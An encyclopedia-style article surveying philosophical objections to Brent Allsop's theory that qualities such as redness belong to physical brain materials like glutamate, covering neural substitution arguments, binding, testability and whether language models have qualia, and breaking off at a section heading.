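# Criticisms of Brent Allsop's qualia theory and of Canonizer, with replies

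## What Allsop claims about experience and the brain

Brent Allsop (born 1959) is an American software engineer who has argued for more than two decades that experiments could reveal what conscious experience is made of. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's page *Brent Allsop*, he also founded Canonizer, a website, opened in 2006, where people sign up to support written positions on disputed questions.

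The argument is about qualia (singular: quale), the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. A neuroscientist can list the cells that fire when somebody looks at a strawberry, but the list doesn't seem to include how the strawberry looks. The "hard problem" is the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why brain activity comes with any experience at all. Allsop thinks the name is misleading, and that the one task is to find out which of the things going on in the brain a person experiences as red. *Physicists Don't Understand Color* (2023), a nine-page paper in the *Journal of NeuroPhilosophy*, is Allsop's fullest statement of this view.

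### The strawberry argument

The paper describes seeing as a chain of causes. A ripe strawberry reflects light of about 650 nanometres, the light lands on the retina, the retina sends signals down the optic nerve, the brain processes them, and the person then knows by sight that something red is there. Asked which link in this chain has the quality that the person experiences, most people would say the strawberry, and a physicist might say the light.

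If a device in the chain swaps red and green, the strawberry looks green. When the device is a pair of coloured glasses, this is easy to explain, because green light is reaching the retina. Allsop then moves the device to between the retina and the optic nerve, where it swaps signals instead of light. The strawberry hasn't changed and red light still reaches the retina, yet the strawberry seems green. Since the greenness can't belong to the fruit or the light, Allsop assigns it to the person's knowledge of the strawberry, at the far end of the chain. *Representational Qualia Theory* (Allsop 2010), a paper finished in 2001, made the same argument with a green tree and a computer-controlled splice in the optic nerve. In a 2024 talk, *All Spirit is Matter*, Allsop also mentions dreams, which make much the same point because people dream in colour with their eyes shut.

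This shows that the colour a person experiences depends on what happens after the retina, but it doesn't show what about the brain determines that colour. Swapping the signals changes at once which cells fire, which chemicals they release and where, and what the brain does next, because the person will now group the strawberry with the grass and call it green.

Because of that last change, a functionalist can accept the whole argument. Functionalism is the view that experience depends on what a system's parts do and how they are organised, whatever they are made of. If the parts of a silicon brain affected one another just as the parts of a human brain do, a functionalist would expect it to see red as the human does. People often confuse this view with behaviourism, which considers only what a creature visibly does. Jason Resch, a functionalist who has argued with Allsop for years, said in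 a discussion started by Swobe (2025), *Philosophy of Mind Assessment app*, that functionalists care about the processes and causal relations deep inside the brain and rather little about outward behaviour. Rapaport's *A Role for Qualia* compares qualia with numbers. Mathematicians can build the number 3 out of various sets, any of which will do if it plays the role of 3. Similarly, some physical process plays the role of red in a thinking system. The device behind the retina changes which process gets that role when a strawberry comes into view, so a functionalist would also predict that the strawberry looks green.

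It also does not follow from "the experience depends on the brain" that "something in the brain has the quality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* explains that academic philosophers who hold these theories try to account for felt qualities as a kind of representing. They can say that the brain represents the strawberry as green without anything in the head being green, much as a sentence in black ink can describe a green strawberry. Allsop also uses the word "representational", but he means something stronger, that the brain represents the strawberry *with* a quality that is really there.

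### Red, redness and qualia blindness

Allsop thinks ordinary language hides all this, because "red" is used for the fruit, the light and the experience. The paper therefore uses "red" for the property of things that reflect or emit red light, at the start of the chain, and "redness" for the property of a person's knowledge of red things, at the end. Allsop calls a language with a single word for both "qualia blind". With two words, a person can at least state the possibility that worries Allsop: "My redness is like your greenness, both of which we call red."

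A figure in the paper illustrates this with two people and a robot. One person represents red things with redness, and the other with the quality that the first person would call greenness. The robot stores only the word "red" and needs a dictionary to interpret it. Allsop's point is that there is something it is like to be either of the people, but nothing it is like to be the robot. A revised version of the paper from September 2023, *Physicists Don't Yet Understand Color Qualities*, adds a third person to the figure.

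The reader has to accept more in the figure than in the strawberry example. Somebody whose signals have just been swapped will notice and say that the strawberry looks green, whereas the two people in the figure both say "red" and may never find out that they differ. A functionalist can allow for such a pair if their brains are organised differently in some way, but not if the organisation is the same throughout and only the material differs. A functionalist needn't credit the robot with experience either, because a machine that stores one word is organised nothing like a person. The drawing therefore doesn't settle whether a machine organised like a person would have experience.

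Allsop also accuses neuroscience of qualia blindness. Some laboratories can reconstruct roughly what a person is watching from a brain scan. They record each person's responses to known images and use them to build a map from that person's responses to images. In *Detecting Qualia*, a 2015 talk, Allsop explained the problem with a toy world in which one brain chemical, glutamate, has redness and another, glycine, has greenness. Two people with inverted qualities look at the same strawberry, and one brain shows glutamate while the other shows glycine. The researchers calibrate both maps against the strawberry itself, so they colour glutamate red in one map and glycine red in the other. This gives two identical pictures and removes a difference that was present in the data. Allsop reports asking Jack Gallant, who did research of this kind, how the colours got into the pictures, and being told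 that the team had simply false-coloured them.

This point about method is correct, but it hardly counts against the experimenters, who wanted to recover the picture and never claimed to recover what seeing it felt like. It is much harder to say what Allsop would calibrate against instead, and the dispute over whether anyone can test the theory depends on the answer.

### Binding and the dictionary

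A person looking at a strawberry plant experiences the red patch, the leaves around it and the thought of eating the fruit as one experience. Allsop calls this joining "computational binding" or, in later messages, "subjective binding". An ordinary computer does a version of it by loading values into registers, the small stores inside its processor, and comparing them with logic gates. This takes a lot of circuitry, so the processor handles only a few values at a time and relies on speed to get through the pixels of the strawberry one after another. Allsop pictures the brain as a processor that compares everything at once and works directly on redness and greenness rather than on numbers. Whatever the brain isn't binding at a given moment, such as a memory the person isn't recalling, stays unconscious.

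Allsop's favourite evidence that something binds what a person sees into one experience is the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half holds knowledge of half the visual scene, yet people see one scene. In a 2025 discussion thread, *Chat GPT easily gets qualities and can probably describes them better than I do*, Allsop went further and claimed that binding must involve more than cause and effect, because it gives a person direct knowledge of two qualities together, and that knowledge can't be mistaken. Stathis Papaioannou, another regular opponent, saw no difficulty, since a self-driving car combines data from cameras, lidar and sonar without a special binding circuit. The car is a good example of combining data, but Allsop would deny that it experiences anything, so it doesn't answer Allsop's question. However, Allsop says little about how binding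 works, suggesting that neurons or perhaps quantum entanglement might do it, without giving a mechanism for either.

Allsop also holds that computers need a dictionary and brains don't. A 1 in a computer can be five volts on a wire or a hole in a punched card, because engineers wanted the same program to run on different hardware. Nothing about five volts makes it a 1, so somebody has to supply the rule that five volts means 1. Words need a dictionary too, since a reader who knows no English can't get from the letters r-e-d to the colour. But nobody has to look up what their own redness stands for. It "is just a fact", Allsop (2022) wrote in *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, a message to the Extropy mailing list. If someone's redness turned into blueness, they would notice and say so, whereas a program carries on as before when engineers change the hardware underneath it.

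Confusingly, Allsop also uses "dictionary" for something science lacks, a table matching descriptions of the brain to the qualities people experience. This is consistent with his other use, because the table is only needed by someone reading a description of another person's brain, and people know their own redness without it. Allsop uses this to explain why a surgeon who opens a skull sees no redness inside. The surgeon learns what light the tissue reflects, but that description doesn't convey what the tissue is like for its owner. In the toy world of the 2015 talk, glutamate has the redness in a living brain, but a pile of it would look white because it reflects white light.

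Resch (2022), replying on the list under the same title, granted that redness seems like a brute fact to a mind but denied that this makes it a basic property of the brain's material. Resch quoted Chalmers's explanation that the parts of a system that report on colour have access to the result of the colour processing, a position in a three-dimensional space of possible colours, but not to the wavelengths or nerve signals that produced it. Such a system could tell red from green but could say only that they differ, not how. It would therefore report redness as a plain fact even if redness were a complicated form of organisation. This doesn't show that functionalists are right, but it does mean that Allsop needs a further premise to get from "redness needs no dictionary" to "redness belongs to the material".

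### Glutamate as an example

Allsop's concrete candidate for redness is nearly always glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells release to excite their neighbours. The paper suggests that, for all anyone knows, glutamate behaves as it does in a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) because of some quality it has, and that quality could be redness. If seeing red things involved glutamate in one person and glycine in another, then "my redness is like your greenness" could be restated in chemical terms.

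In the paper, Allsop calls this "probably an overly simplistic hypothesis", if only because there are so many shades of red, but he keeps it because it is simple and easy to falsify. One person who experienced redness without glutamate would disprove it. The hypothesis looks doubtful even without an experiment, since glutamate is the most common excitatory transmitter in the brain and is involved in hearing and movement as well as sight.

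Allsop doesn't always treat glutamate as only an example, though. On 28 July 2025 Allsop told Papaioannou that glutamate was only one of many possible theories. Eleven days later Gordon Swobe asked whether the experience of red reduces to physics, chemistry and biology, and Allsop said yes, adding that the description of glutamate reacting in a synapse "is a description of redness". Perhaps that was shorthand, but it gives critics some reason to think glutamate is Allsop's actual belief.

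Allsop added in the same message that nobody could learn from the description what redness is like. Swobe replied that this *is* the explanatory gap, the philosopher Joseph Levine's name for the distance between a physical account of the brain and the felt quality. A week later, Allsop restated the view that such terms come from thinking about qualities in the wrong way, and that the remaining problem is one of mapping. But a finished map would show which process is redness, not why that process has that quality and no other. Allsop seems content to leave this as a fact about the world. People who think the hard problem is to explain that "why" will feel that Allsop has changed the question.

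In every version of his theory, Allsop claims that something in the brain behaves as it does *because of* its redness. He holds that qualities have effects and are not just by-products of brain processes.

### The broad theory and Allsop's own view

Allsop defends a broad theory and a narrower one, often in the same paragraph, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

The broad theory, Representational Qualia Theory, states that conscious knowledge consists of qualities such as redness, bound together. It leaves open whether those qualities are chemicals, patterns of firing, fields or functions. On Canonizer it is a "super-camp", a position that states what several rival "sub-camps", some of them functionalist, have in common. In a PhilPapers forum post titled *Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"*, Allsop counted the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a famous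 sceptic about qualia, among those who agree with the theory. Allsop explained that the functionalists define "quale" in a "light" way, while the dualists (who hold that experience has properties beyond the ones physics describes) define it in the classic way, as something ineffable.

Allsop's own position, the physical-qualities view, is that redness belongs to some particular physical thing in the brain, and that nothing else could replace that thing. In August 2025 Allsop called this materialism, on which "qualities are physically fundamental", and contrasted it with functionalism, on which "qualities arise from function". Allsop conceded in the 2022 message to the Extropy list that functionalists are more numerous. The glutamate hypothesis is one version of the physical-qualities view. If glutamate turned out to have nothing to do with redness, some other physical thing might. Even if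 no particular material mattered, Representational Qualia Theory could still be true.

Allsop's paper blurs this distinction by saying that all supporters of the broad theory define consciousness as "computationally bound elemental intrinsic qualities like redness and greenness". In philosophy, an intrinsic property is usually one that a thing has regardless of its relations to other things. Functionalists believe that a quality is a matter of relations, so they can accept Allsop's definition only by reading "intrinsic" loosely. The strawberry argument supports the broad theory at most, because it gives no reason to prefer glutamate, or any other material, to a pattern of activity.

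### Where the criticism comes from

A search by title finds copies of the 2023 paper but no scholarly reply to it. The criticism that names Allsop comes from mailing lists and discussion groups, often from people who have had the same argument with Allsop many times.

Resch made the functionalist objection, that the material does not matter, on the Extropy list in May 2022, during an exchange about whether replacing brain cells with equivalent parts would change a person's experience. This objection challenges the physical-qualities view but not the broad theory. On 28 July 2025, Papaioannou posted a different objection, written by ChatGPT, in a Google group called The Important Questions, with a note of agreement. The objection is that Allsop's claims about binding assume what they are supposed to prove, and that no experiment could count against them. Since binding is part of Representational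 Qualia Theory, this objection also applies to the broad theory. The remaining objection is that the number of people who back a camp on Canonizer is no evidence that the camp is right. It applies to the last pages of the 2023 paper, where Allsop presents the site's counts as signs of an emerging consensus while admitting that the sample is still small.

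## Would replacing brain parts change experience?

Functionalists rest much of their case against Allsop on the neural substitution argument. Imagine that a surgeon takes out part of a person's brain and puts in a part made of something else that does the same job. Functionalists hold that the person would go on seeing red exactly as before, so the original material was never what mattered. Allsop (2016), in *Do digital computers feel?*, a long thread on the Extropy list, traced the idea to Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, though the versions people usually cite are by Chalmers. Two months later, in the same thread, Papaioannou (2017) boiled it down to five lines, which come to this:

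1. The brain is a system of parts.
2. Each part interacts with the parts next to it.
3. If a different part interacts with those neighbours just as the old one did, the whole system will behave as before.
4. So if the old part was essential to qualia, swapping it would change the person's qualia but not the person's behaviour.
5. Think about what that would mean.

In the last line, Papaioannou invites the reader to picture someone whose strawberries no longer look red but who sincerely insists that they look the same as always. Anyone who finds this absurd is assuming that people notice large changes in their own experience and that noticing affects what the brain does. Philosophers mostly argue about that assumption, and about whether a part of the kind described in line 3 could exist.

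Papaioannou also gave an example using Allsop's toy world, in which glutamate has redness and glycine has greenness. Replacing the glutamate in a synapse with glycine stops the synapse working, because glycine doesn't fit glutamate receptors. Replacing only the receptors stops it too. But if somebody replaces both, and the glycine receptors open the same sort of ion channels, the receiving neuron fires exactly when it would have before. (Natural glycine receptors mostly inhibit neurons, so somebody would have to engineer these.) Everything downstream, including the muscles of speech, then works as usual, and the person reports that strawberries look the same. Papaioannou thought this ruled out every candidate, not just glutamate, because anyone could make the same kind of swap with any other material.

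### Fading and dancing qualia

On 1 May 2022 Resch copied a long passage from Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* to the list and asked Allsop where the error was. The same case appears almost word for word in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995), which argues that any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences.

Chalmers imagines a person at a basketball game whose neurons are replaced, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same work. If the all-silicon brain has no experience, then either experience vanishes when a single neuron is replaced, which would be a break in the laws of nature unlike any other, or it fades gradually. If it fades, then halfway through the process the person, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees tepid pink where the players' shirts are bright red, yet exclaims about how bright they are. Chalmers finds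 it very hard to believe that Joe could reason perfectly well and still be wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

This would show that the silicon brain has experiences, but they might differ from the original brain's, and that is the possibility Allsop cares about. Chalmers supposes that full replacement would turn a red experience into a blue one, and divides the replacement into ten steps. Red and blue differ too much for all ten steps to be unnoticeable, so at least one step, which replaces a tenth of the brain, must make a noticeable difference. Now a surgeon installs the silicon version of that tenth as a backup beside the original neurons, with a switch between them. When someone flips the switch, the person's experience of an apple on the desk changes from red to blue, and flipping it back and forth makes the colour alternate. But the rest of the brain gets the same signals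 either way, so the person doesn't react or remark on anything. Chalmers argues that the system could not even form the thought that something has changed.

Chalmers accepts that all of this is logically possible but finds it far less plausible than the alternative. He adds that molecules in a working brain change all the time, so if the material mattered, our experience of colour could be changing now without our noticing. This need not be a problem for Allsop, because on his theory replacing one glutamate molecule with another makes no difference to experience.

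### Allsop predicts that the substitution will fail

Allsop replied on 2 May that the argument assumes that neurons do only what a computer's logic gates do and that the substitution will succeed. He rejected both assumptions. When the surgeon reaches the first pixel of redness and replaces it with something else, he said, a system that really has redness must be able to report the change, and a system that can't isn't doing everything the original did. He therefore predicted that no functionalist will ever build a working substitute, in which case nobody's qualia will fade or dance.

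Allsop agrees with Chalmers that the person would notice a change in experience. Chalmers concludes that the experience can't have changed, while Allsop concludes that the substitute can't exist. Chalmers allowed for this possibility in 1995. He wrote that if silicon could not do a neuron's job, silicon brains would be irrelevant to the principle, which concerns only systems that share the brain's organisation. So Allsop's prediction could come true without refuting the principle, but functionalists could then no longer use the principle to conclude that a silicon brain would see red.

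I don't think Allsop has justified this prediction, though. His claim that a system with redness must report a change doesn't explain how the altered pixel would affect what the person says. If the substitute sends its neighbours the same signals as before, the rest of the brain has nothing new to report. For the swap to fail, redness must affect the surrounding tissue in a way that no substitute can copy, and Allsop needs to specify that effect.

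His attempt to do so goes back to December 2016. An XOR gate is a small circuit that compares two inputs and shows whether they differ. Allsop imagined a neuron that does this with chemicals, firing if the same transmitter arrives at both of its synapses and staying quiet otherwise. (A gate that fires on a match is strictly an XNOR gate, but this doesn't affect the argument.) He then imagined replacing the parts one at a time. First, a silicon input cell puts out a positive voltage to stand for glutamate, and a translator turns that voltage into real glutamate for the comparison neuron. Next, a silicon comparator replaces the neuron, and another translator turns glutamate from the remaining cell into voltage. The finished gate fires in the same cases as the original but compares voltages instead of chemicals. Allsop took this to be the flaw in the substitution argument, because the two systems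 function alike but compare different qualities.

Pointing to the physical difference between the two gates doesn't answer Allsop's opponents, because none of them deny it. By granting that the gates function identically, he also grants the situation Chalmers's switch depends on, since a gate with the same output cannot make the person say anything different. In 2022 Allsop denied that such a substitute is possible. That reply is better, but it requires him to give up the lesson he drew from the gates.

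Papaioannou answered the XOR case in January 2017. Allsop had objected that an artificial neuron detects only an "abstracted representation" of glutamate. Papaioannou replied that it must detect glutamate itself or it wouldn't work, and that chemists measure glutamate without caring whether it has redness. He argued that if the artificial neuron fires when the original would have, the person will say that the strawberries look the same as before the implant. He asked how someone could lose their qualia and not notice.

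Allsop next applied the comparison neuron to the glycine example. Before the swap, one input carries glutamate and the other glycine, and the neuron correctly signals that they differ. After the swap, both carry glycine, but the neuron still signals a difference. Allsop (2017), in *Theoretical Breakthrough?*, called this a "trick" that removes the ability to tell qualities apart. Whether it does depends on what the neuron was responding to. If it was sensitive to whether the two chemicals matched, the swap would change its firing, and Papaioannou would not count that as a successful substitution. A proper substitute would have to preserve that sensitivity. If the swap doesn't change its firing, the neuron was only telling one input line from another, not comparing chemicals. Papaioannou's account of the synapse favours the second possibility, because the transmitter mainly leaves behind a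 change of voltage in the receiving cell.

Allsop also suggested binding both the altered system and an unaltered copy to a monitor, so that the monitor would detect the change. But the monitor is just another neighbour of the new part, so if that part affects it as the old one did, it will detect no difference.

Ben Zaiboc thought that, at root, they disagreed because Allsop believes that what goes on inside the interacting parts matters, while the others believe that only the interactions do. Allsop replied that this was close, but that the ability to report a difference mattered too. This reply creates a difficulty for him because a report is an interaction.

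### Mirror-image glutamate and the black box

Allsop's other assumption, that neurons are like logic gates, is not part of the argument. Rafal Smigrodzki made this point on the same day in May 2022 with an example that involves no computer. The brain uses L-glutamate, and D-glutamate is its mirror image. Smigrodzki imagined a brain genetically engineered to use D-glutamate instead. It would need redesigned receptors, an enzyme to convert one form into the other, and perhaps other small changes, but its neurons would signal to each other as usual. If the chemical structure of glutamate determined a person's qualia, this brain would have different ones. Smigrodzki concluded that if a piece of it could replace a piece of an ordinary brain without changing the pattern of activity or the behaviour, glutamate would have nothing to do with qualia.

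The conclusion again depends on the claim that people notice changes in their experience, since unchanged behaviour doesn't by itself show unchanged qualia. Allsop could also answer that D-glutamate has redness too, because it is nearly the same substance. But he would then have to decide whether glycine with matching receptors has redness, and whether any other chemical made to do the same job has it. If they all did, "redness" would refer to the job these chemicals do.

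Papaioannou generalised the example to a black box that interacts with the brain in the same way as the tissue it replaces. The box's contents don't matter and could be silicon, engineered tissue or something nobody has thought of.

### Would a failed substitution need new physics?

Resch challenged the prediction itself. He wrote that functionalists claim a computer with the right program can be like a brain, not that the brain is like a computer. A computer with enough memory can simulate anything that obeys computable laws, meaning laws whose results a step-by-step procedure can work out, and according to Resch all known physical laws are of this kind. So if no computer could match a neuron, he argued, some undiscovered, uncomputable physics must help determine whether neurons fire. Allsop could either keep qualia simple and primitive and accept uncomputable laws, or keep physics computable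 and accept that even redness is a complex form of organisation. Resch preferred the second option and compared it with biology's abandonment of the *élan vital*, the life force once thought to explain why living matter grows and moves. He also asked whether there was a third possibility.

Calculating what a thing does is different from doing it. A computer can calculate a magnet's pull to any precision and still not pick up a nail. Similarly, a chip might calculate a neuron's next spike correctly and still fail to affect the neighbouring cells as the neuron did. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) credits Rosa Cao, Ned Block, Peter Godfrey-Smith and others with the argument that a strict functional duplicate in silicon is probably impossible, because neurons rely on low-level processes such as the diffusion of nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through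 the surrounding tissue. A computer can calculate this diffusion, but probably nobody can copy such processes without copying the chemistry.

Allsop (2025), in *Chat GPT easily gets qualities and can probably describes them better*, gave a more exotic case, in which a quantum state has redness and entanglement does the binding. Quantum mechanics is also computable, but calculating what entangled particles will do doesn't entangle a computer with them. The case works as an example of how substitution could fail, but it is a guess as a description of the brain.

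Primitive qualities also do not require uncomputable laws. Electric charge is as primitive as anything in physics and obeys computable laws, so redness might too. In August 2025 Allsop said that science's current descriptions of the brain may already describe redness. On that view his theory needs no new physics, and Resch's dilemma fails.

The black box is harder for Allsop to answer. It has to affect the surrounding tissue as the original did, and by the same means. If the neighbours respond to nitric oxide, the box must release nitric oxide, and if they respond to an electric field, it must produce the field. The box therefore produces these effects instead of only calculating them, but that is true by definition and doesn't show that anyone could build such a box from anything but neurons. The box may leave out only effects that make no difference to the rest of the brain. Someone else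 could say that redness is one of these, but Allsop can't, because he holds that qualities make things happen.

Allsop therefore needs redness to influence its neighbours in a way that nothing else could. Even if it did, a long run of failed substitutions would not show that redness belongs to the material. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey that sorts theories of consciousness by the kind of thing they say it depends on, distinguishes a material that itself constitutes consciousness from one that is merely necessary, under the laws of nature, to perform the function. A functionalist could accept that only neurons can do what neurons do, so the failures would fit functionalism as well as they fit Allsop's view.

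### Which premises philosophers dispute

The argument still has defenders. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* calls a sudden loss of experience "highly implausible" if behaviour, memory and the system's model of itself all survive. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents a cruder version in order to answer it: replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so experience stays the same, and so on to the last neuron. By that reasoning, a heap of sand is still a heap when one grain is left. Chalmers avoids this mistake because he allows that experience might fade by degrees and objects only to what people partway through the replacement would be like.

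Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, challenges the argument's account of people partway through the replacement. He grants for the sake of argument that the chips work, and he doesn't deny that rational people generally know their own experiences. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity in a *brain*, much as water is H2O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing with the pattern counts as a brain. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, Joe never sees tepid pink. It is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has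 no other, so no one is ever definitely conscious and badly wrong about their experience.

An obvious objection to this is that replacing only the neurons for vision should leave someone who hears and thinks but sees nothing, and who still claims to see. Mogensen answers with holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole, so nobody can remove vision and leave the rest intact. Holism is controversial, but Chalmers himself accepts it, with some caveats.

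None of this helps Allsop much. He builds experience out of elemental qualities, pixel by pixel, and expects the person to report the first pixel that changes, which is very far from holism. Mogensen is also defending the idea that experience could disappear, whereas Allsop needs it to be able to change colour. The dancing case is the argument against a change of colour, although Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger.

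Other philosophers reject the claim that the person would notice. Chalmers says that Joe's mind can't be malfunctioning, because it works exactly as a normal one does. According to Mogensen, Block replies that this begs the question by defining malfunction so that only the organisation counts. Schwitzgebel agrees with Block that introspection deserves little trust here. If experience did fade, the chips would still give introspection its usual inputs, so we should expect it to miss the change. I find that persuasive, and it would let someone who thinks experience requires special materials accept that it could fade unnoticed. But Allsop can't accept this, because he insists that people's direct knowledge of their own qualities can't be mistaken. His theory therefore depends on the substitute being impossible.

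### Language models and their hardware

If qualities belong to physical things, it is natural to ask whether computers have them. In July 2025, after Allsop had shared a conversation with ChatGPT, Papaioannou supposed that each word has a feeling for ChatGPT, utterly unlike human feelings, even though its answers deny it. He asked why it would have that feeling and not another, or none. Allsop objected that the denial would have to be a lie, because nobody can be wrong about their own qualities. But a system could have qualities even if its words were not reports of them, which is all Papaioannou's supposition required.

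On 28 July Allsop gave two more reasons for doubt. He said that the only relevant physical properties of a language model are the voltages on the lines inside the processors, each either on or off, and that he couldn't imagine a voltage having any felt quality. He also said that the designer of a conscious processor, whether an engineer or evolution, selects particular qualities to represent particular information, and that nobody had done this for language models.

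Papaioannou replied that one could just as well describe people as neurons that either fire or don't. In both cases, complicated matter underlies the on and off states, biochemistry in people and doped semiconductors, capacitors and insulators in computers. A model's tokens, the pieces of text it handles, are physical states of that hardware. If Allsop is right that a substance such as glutamate *is* a quale such as redness, he asked, how could anyone know that a language model doesn't have its own qualia, identical to components of its hardware?

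Allsop's inability to imagine this is weak evidence, since most people can't imagine glutamate having a felt quality either, and he asks them to take that idea seriously. The remark about selection is more interesting, but an engineer can only select a quality that already exists. If glutamate has redness, it presumably had it before any animal used it to represent fruit. The lack of a designer might show that a language model doesn't use the qualities of its hardware to represent anything, but it wouldn't show that the hardware has no qualities.

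Allsop could have made more of his point that a program runs the same way on different hardware. So any quality the chip may have doesn't explain why a model writes what it does, and what the model writes about its feelings is no evidence about the qualities of its hardware. But this doesn't answer Papaioannou, who was asking about the hardware itself.

Allsop answered that language models work purely by cause and effect, which is blind to qualia, and that a successful neural substitution would prove only that the new system had no qualia. He ultimately excluded the machine because he thinks nothing in it binds qualities together, not because it is made of the wrong material. Without a mechanism for binding, no engineer could check a chip for it.

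## Can the theory be tested, or does it assume its conclusion?

Allsop has always presented his theory as one for experimenters to settle. One person who experienced redness without glutamate would refute the glutamate hypothesis. Allsop wrote in 2023 that to confirm it, neuroscientists would have to show that conscious minds always experience the same redness when glutamate is bound into them. Both refuting and confirming the hypothesis require knowing when somebody else is experiencing redness.

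Suppose that Ann's brain uses glutamate to represent red things and glycine to represent green things, while Carl's does the reverse. Both call strawberries red and sort coloured cards into the same piles. When they look at a strawberry, an accurate scanner finds glutamate in Ann and glycine in Carl. If glutamate is redness and glycine is greenness, Carl is experiencing greenness and has called it "red" since childhood. If the quality depends on the chemical's function, as functionalists think, Carl is experiencing redness without glutamate, and the hypothesis that glutamate is redness is false. The reports and scans would be the same either way. The scans show a physical difference between Ann and Carl, but only someone who already accepts the hypothesis can infer from this that their experiences differ.

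The test works better within one person, because Ann can compare how the strawberry looks now with how it looked a minute ago. Blocking her glutamate would be a poor test, since the cells would stop signalling and every theory predicts that her vision would suffer. Experimenters would have to replace the glutamate with something that did the same job. If Ann then said that the strawberry looked as red as ever, she would seem to be experiencing redness without glutamate. But this is neural substitution on a small scale, and by 2025 Allsop had a way to discount Ann's report.

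### Three ways of effing the ineffable

Allsop acknowledges part of the difficulty in his paper, which describes three ways of "effing the ineffable", his phrase for telling or showing another person what one's experience is like.

In the weak form, scientists discover which physical thing is redness and then look for it in other people's brains. Allsop concedes that this assumes the same stuff, behaving the same way, has the same quality in everyone. How much he is assuming depends on what "behaving" covers. The glycine in Carl's synapses may react just as Ann's does. If only those reactions count, strawberries look to Carl the way grass looks to Ann. A functionalist would object that Carl's glycine behaves quite differently from Ann's, because strawberries set it off and it leads him to say "red". If that wider role counts too, everybody can accept the assumption, but we can no longer use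 it to infer anything about Carl.

The stronger form starts with something in nature whose quality nobody has ever experienced. Somebody names the quality "grue", binds the thing into their own consciousness, throws a switch and says, "That is what grue is like." Allsop thinks this avoids the assumption. It does for the person who throws the switch, but that person needs the assumption again to say what grue is like for anyone else.

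The strongest form of the test is the neural ponytail, an imagined link between two brains that Allsop borrows from the film *Avatar*. It would bind them as the corpus callosum binds the two halves of one brain. If Ann and Carl hugged while linked, Ann would see what was behind her through Carl's eyes, with reds and greens swapped compared with her own view in front. Allsop says she couldn't be mistaken about this.

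This is the right kind of experiment, because it lets one person compare both colours. But an engineer would have to decide which of Carl's cells to connect to which parts of Ann's brain. If the engineer matches cells by chemistry, Carl's strawberry signals will arrive where Ann's grass signals normally do, and she will presumably say that his strawberry looks green. If the engineer matches cells by function, she will say that it looks red. The result may then reflect the engineer's theory of qualia and not Carl's experience. Allsop could answer that real binding carries the quality itself across, whatever the wiring, but he has not said enough about binding for anyone to build that link.

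### Resch's objections to merging minds

Resch wrote on 25 July 2025 that even if scans of 1,000 people matched, a researcher would have to decide which kind of match mattered: function, biochemistry or neural activity. That decision presupposes a philosophy of mind. Resch also doubted the ponytail, and imagined merging somebody who loves chocolate with somebody who hates it. The merged brain would love it, hate it or have some third reaction, so at least one of the two would not learn what chocolate had been like for the other.

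Allsop replied that chocolate is a needlessly complicated example. He proposed a simpler one, in which one person dislikes redness because of bad experiences and the other likes it because of good ones. The merged mind could be aware of the first person's redness bound to the bad experiences and of the second person's bound to the good ones, which Allsop called "not exactly simple, but doable". This answer is reasonable if a quality stays the same whatever it is bound to, which Resch doubted. On 29 July Resch added that the merged mind would also use its merged hardware to remember how tomatoes used to look, so its memory might not match the original experience.

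Resch then went further and argued that no conscious state can be known from within a different one. For Alice to know Bob's experience, she would have to turn her brain into Bob's, and then it would be Bob who knew it. If that were right, Ann couldn't know today what strawberries looked like to her yesterday, because her conscious state has changed since then. Functionalists can't easily accept that, because the substitution argument relies on people noticing when their experience changes. The doubt about memory is more modest but is a stronger objection to Allsop, who needs the merged person to report what the two people experienced before they merged.

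Resch also questioned whether a colour-blind person's visual cortex could handle the colours that other people see. He said that monkeys' neurons took several weeks to rewire after gene therapy gave the animals a new colour pigment. The scientists who did the experiment drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) reported injecting the eyes of two adult squirrel monkeys, colour-blind from birth, with a virus carrying the gene for a human pigment sensitive to long-wavelength light. The monkeys earned juice by touching a patch of coloured dots among grey ones. In more than a year of testing before the treatment, they always failed with certain blue-greens and red-violets. They began to succeed about 20 weeks after the injections, and the improvement lasted more than two years.

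The eye also took about twenty weeks to make plenty of the pigment. Mancuso and colleagues therefore concluded that the change did not involve rewiring, and suggested that the new signals used the existing blue-yellow circuits. A later review, *Plasticity in perception*, leaves open whether the brain used existing pathways or recalibrated itself. Evidence from humans gives Resch some support. According to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, most women who have four types of colour-detecting cell instead of three don't see an extra dimension of colour, probably because the cortex doesn't use the additional channel.

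So an adult brain can sometimes use a new kind of colour signal straight away, which is mildly encouraging for Allsop. But the experiment changed the monkeys' eyes and measured which colours the animals could tell apart. Mancuso and colleagues said they couldn't know whether the monkeys had new sensations of red and green.

Resch also doubted whether redness is elemental, since every colour might change a little when a visual system gains a dimension. In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, Fleming and Shea describe a similar view, that what it is like to see one colour depends on the whole range of colours a person could see. They also describe a rival view, that people experience only the relations between colours that are actually present. They suggest altering part of the range with brain stimulation or training and seeing what happens to the rest. If the first view is right,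 linking a colour-blind brain to an ordinary one could alter the qualities the link was meant to compare.

### Comparing colour across people

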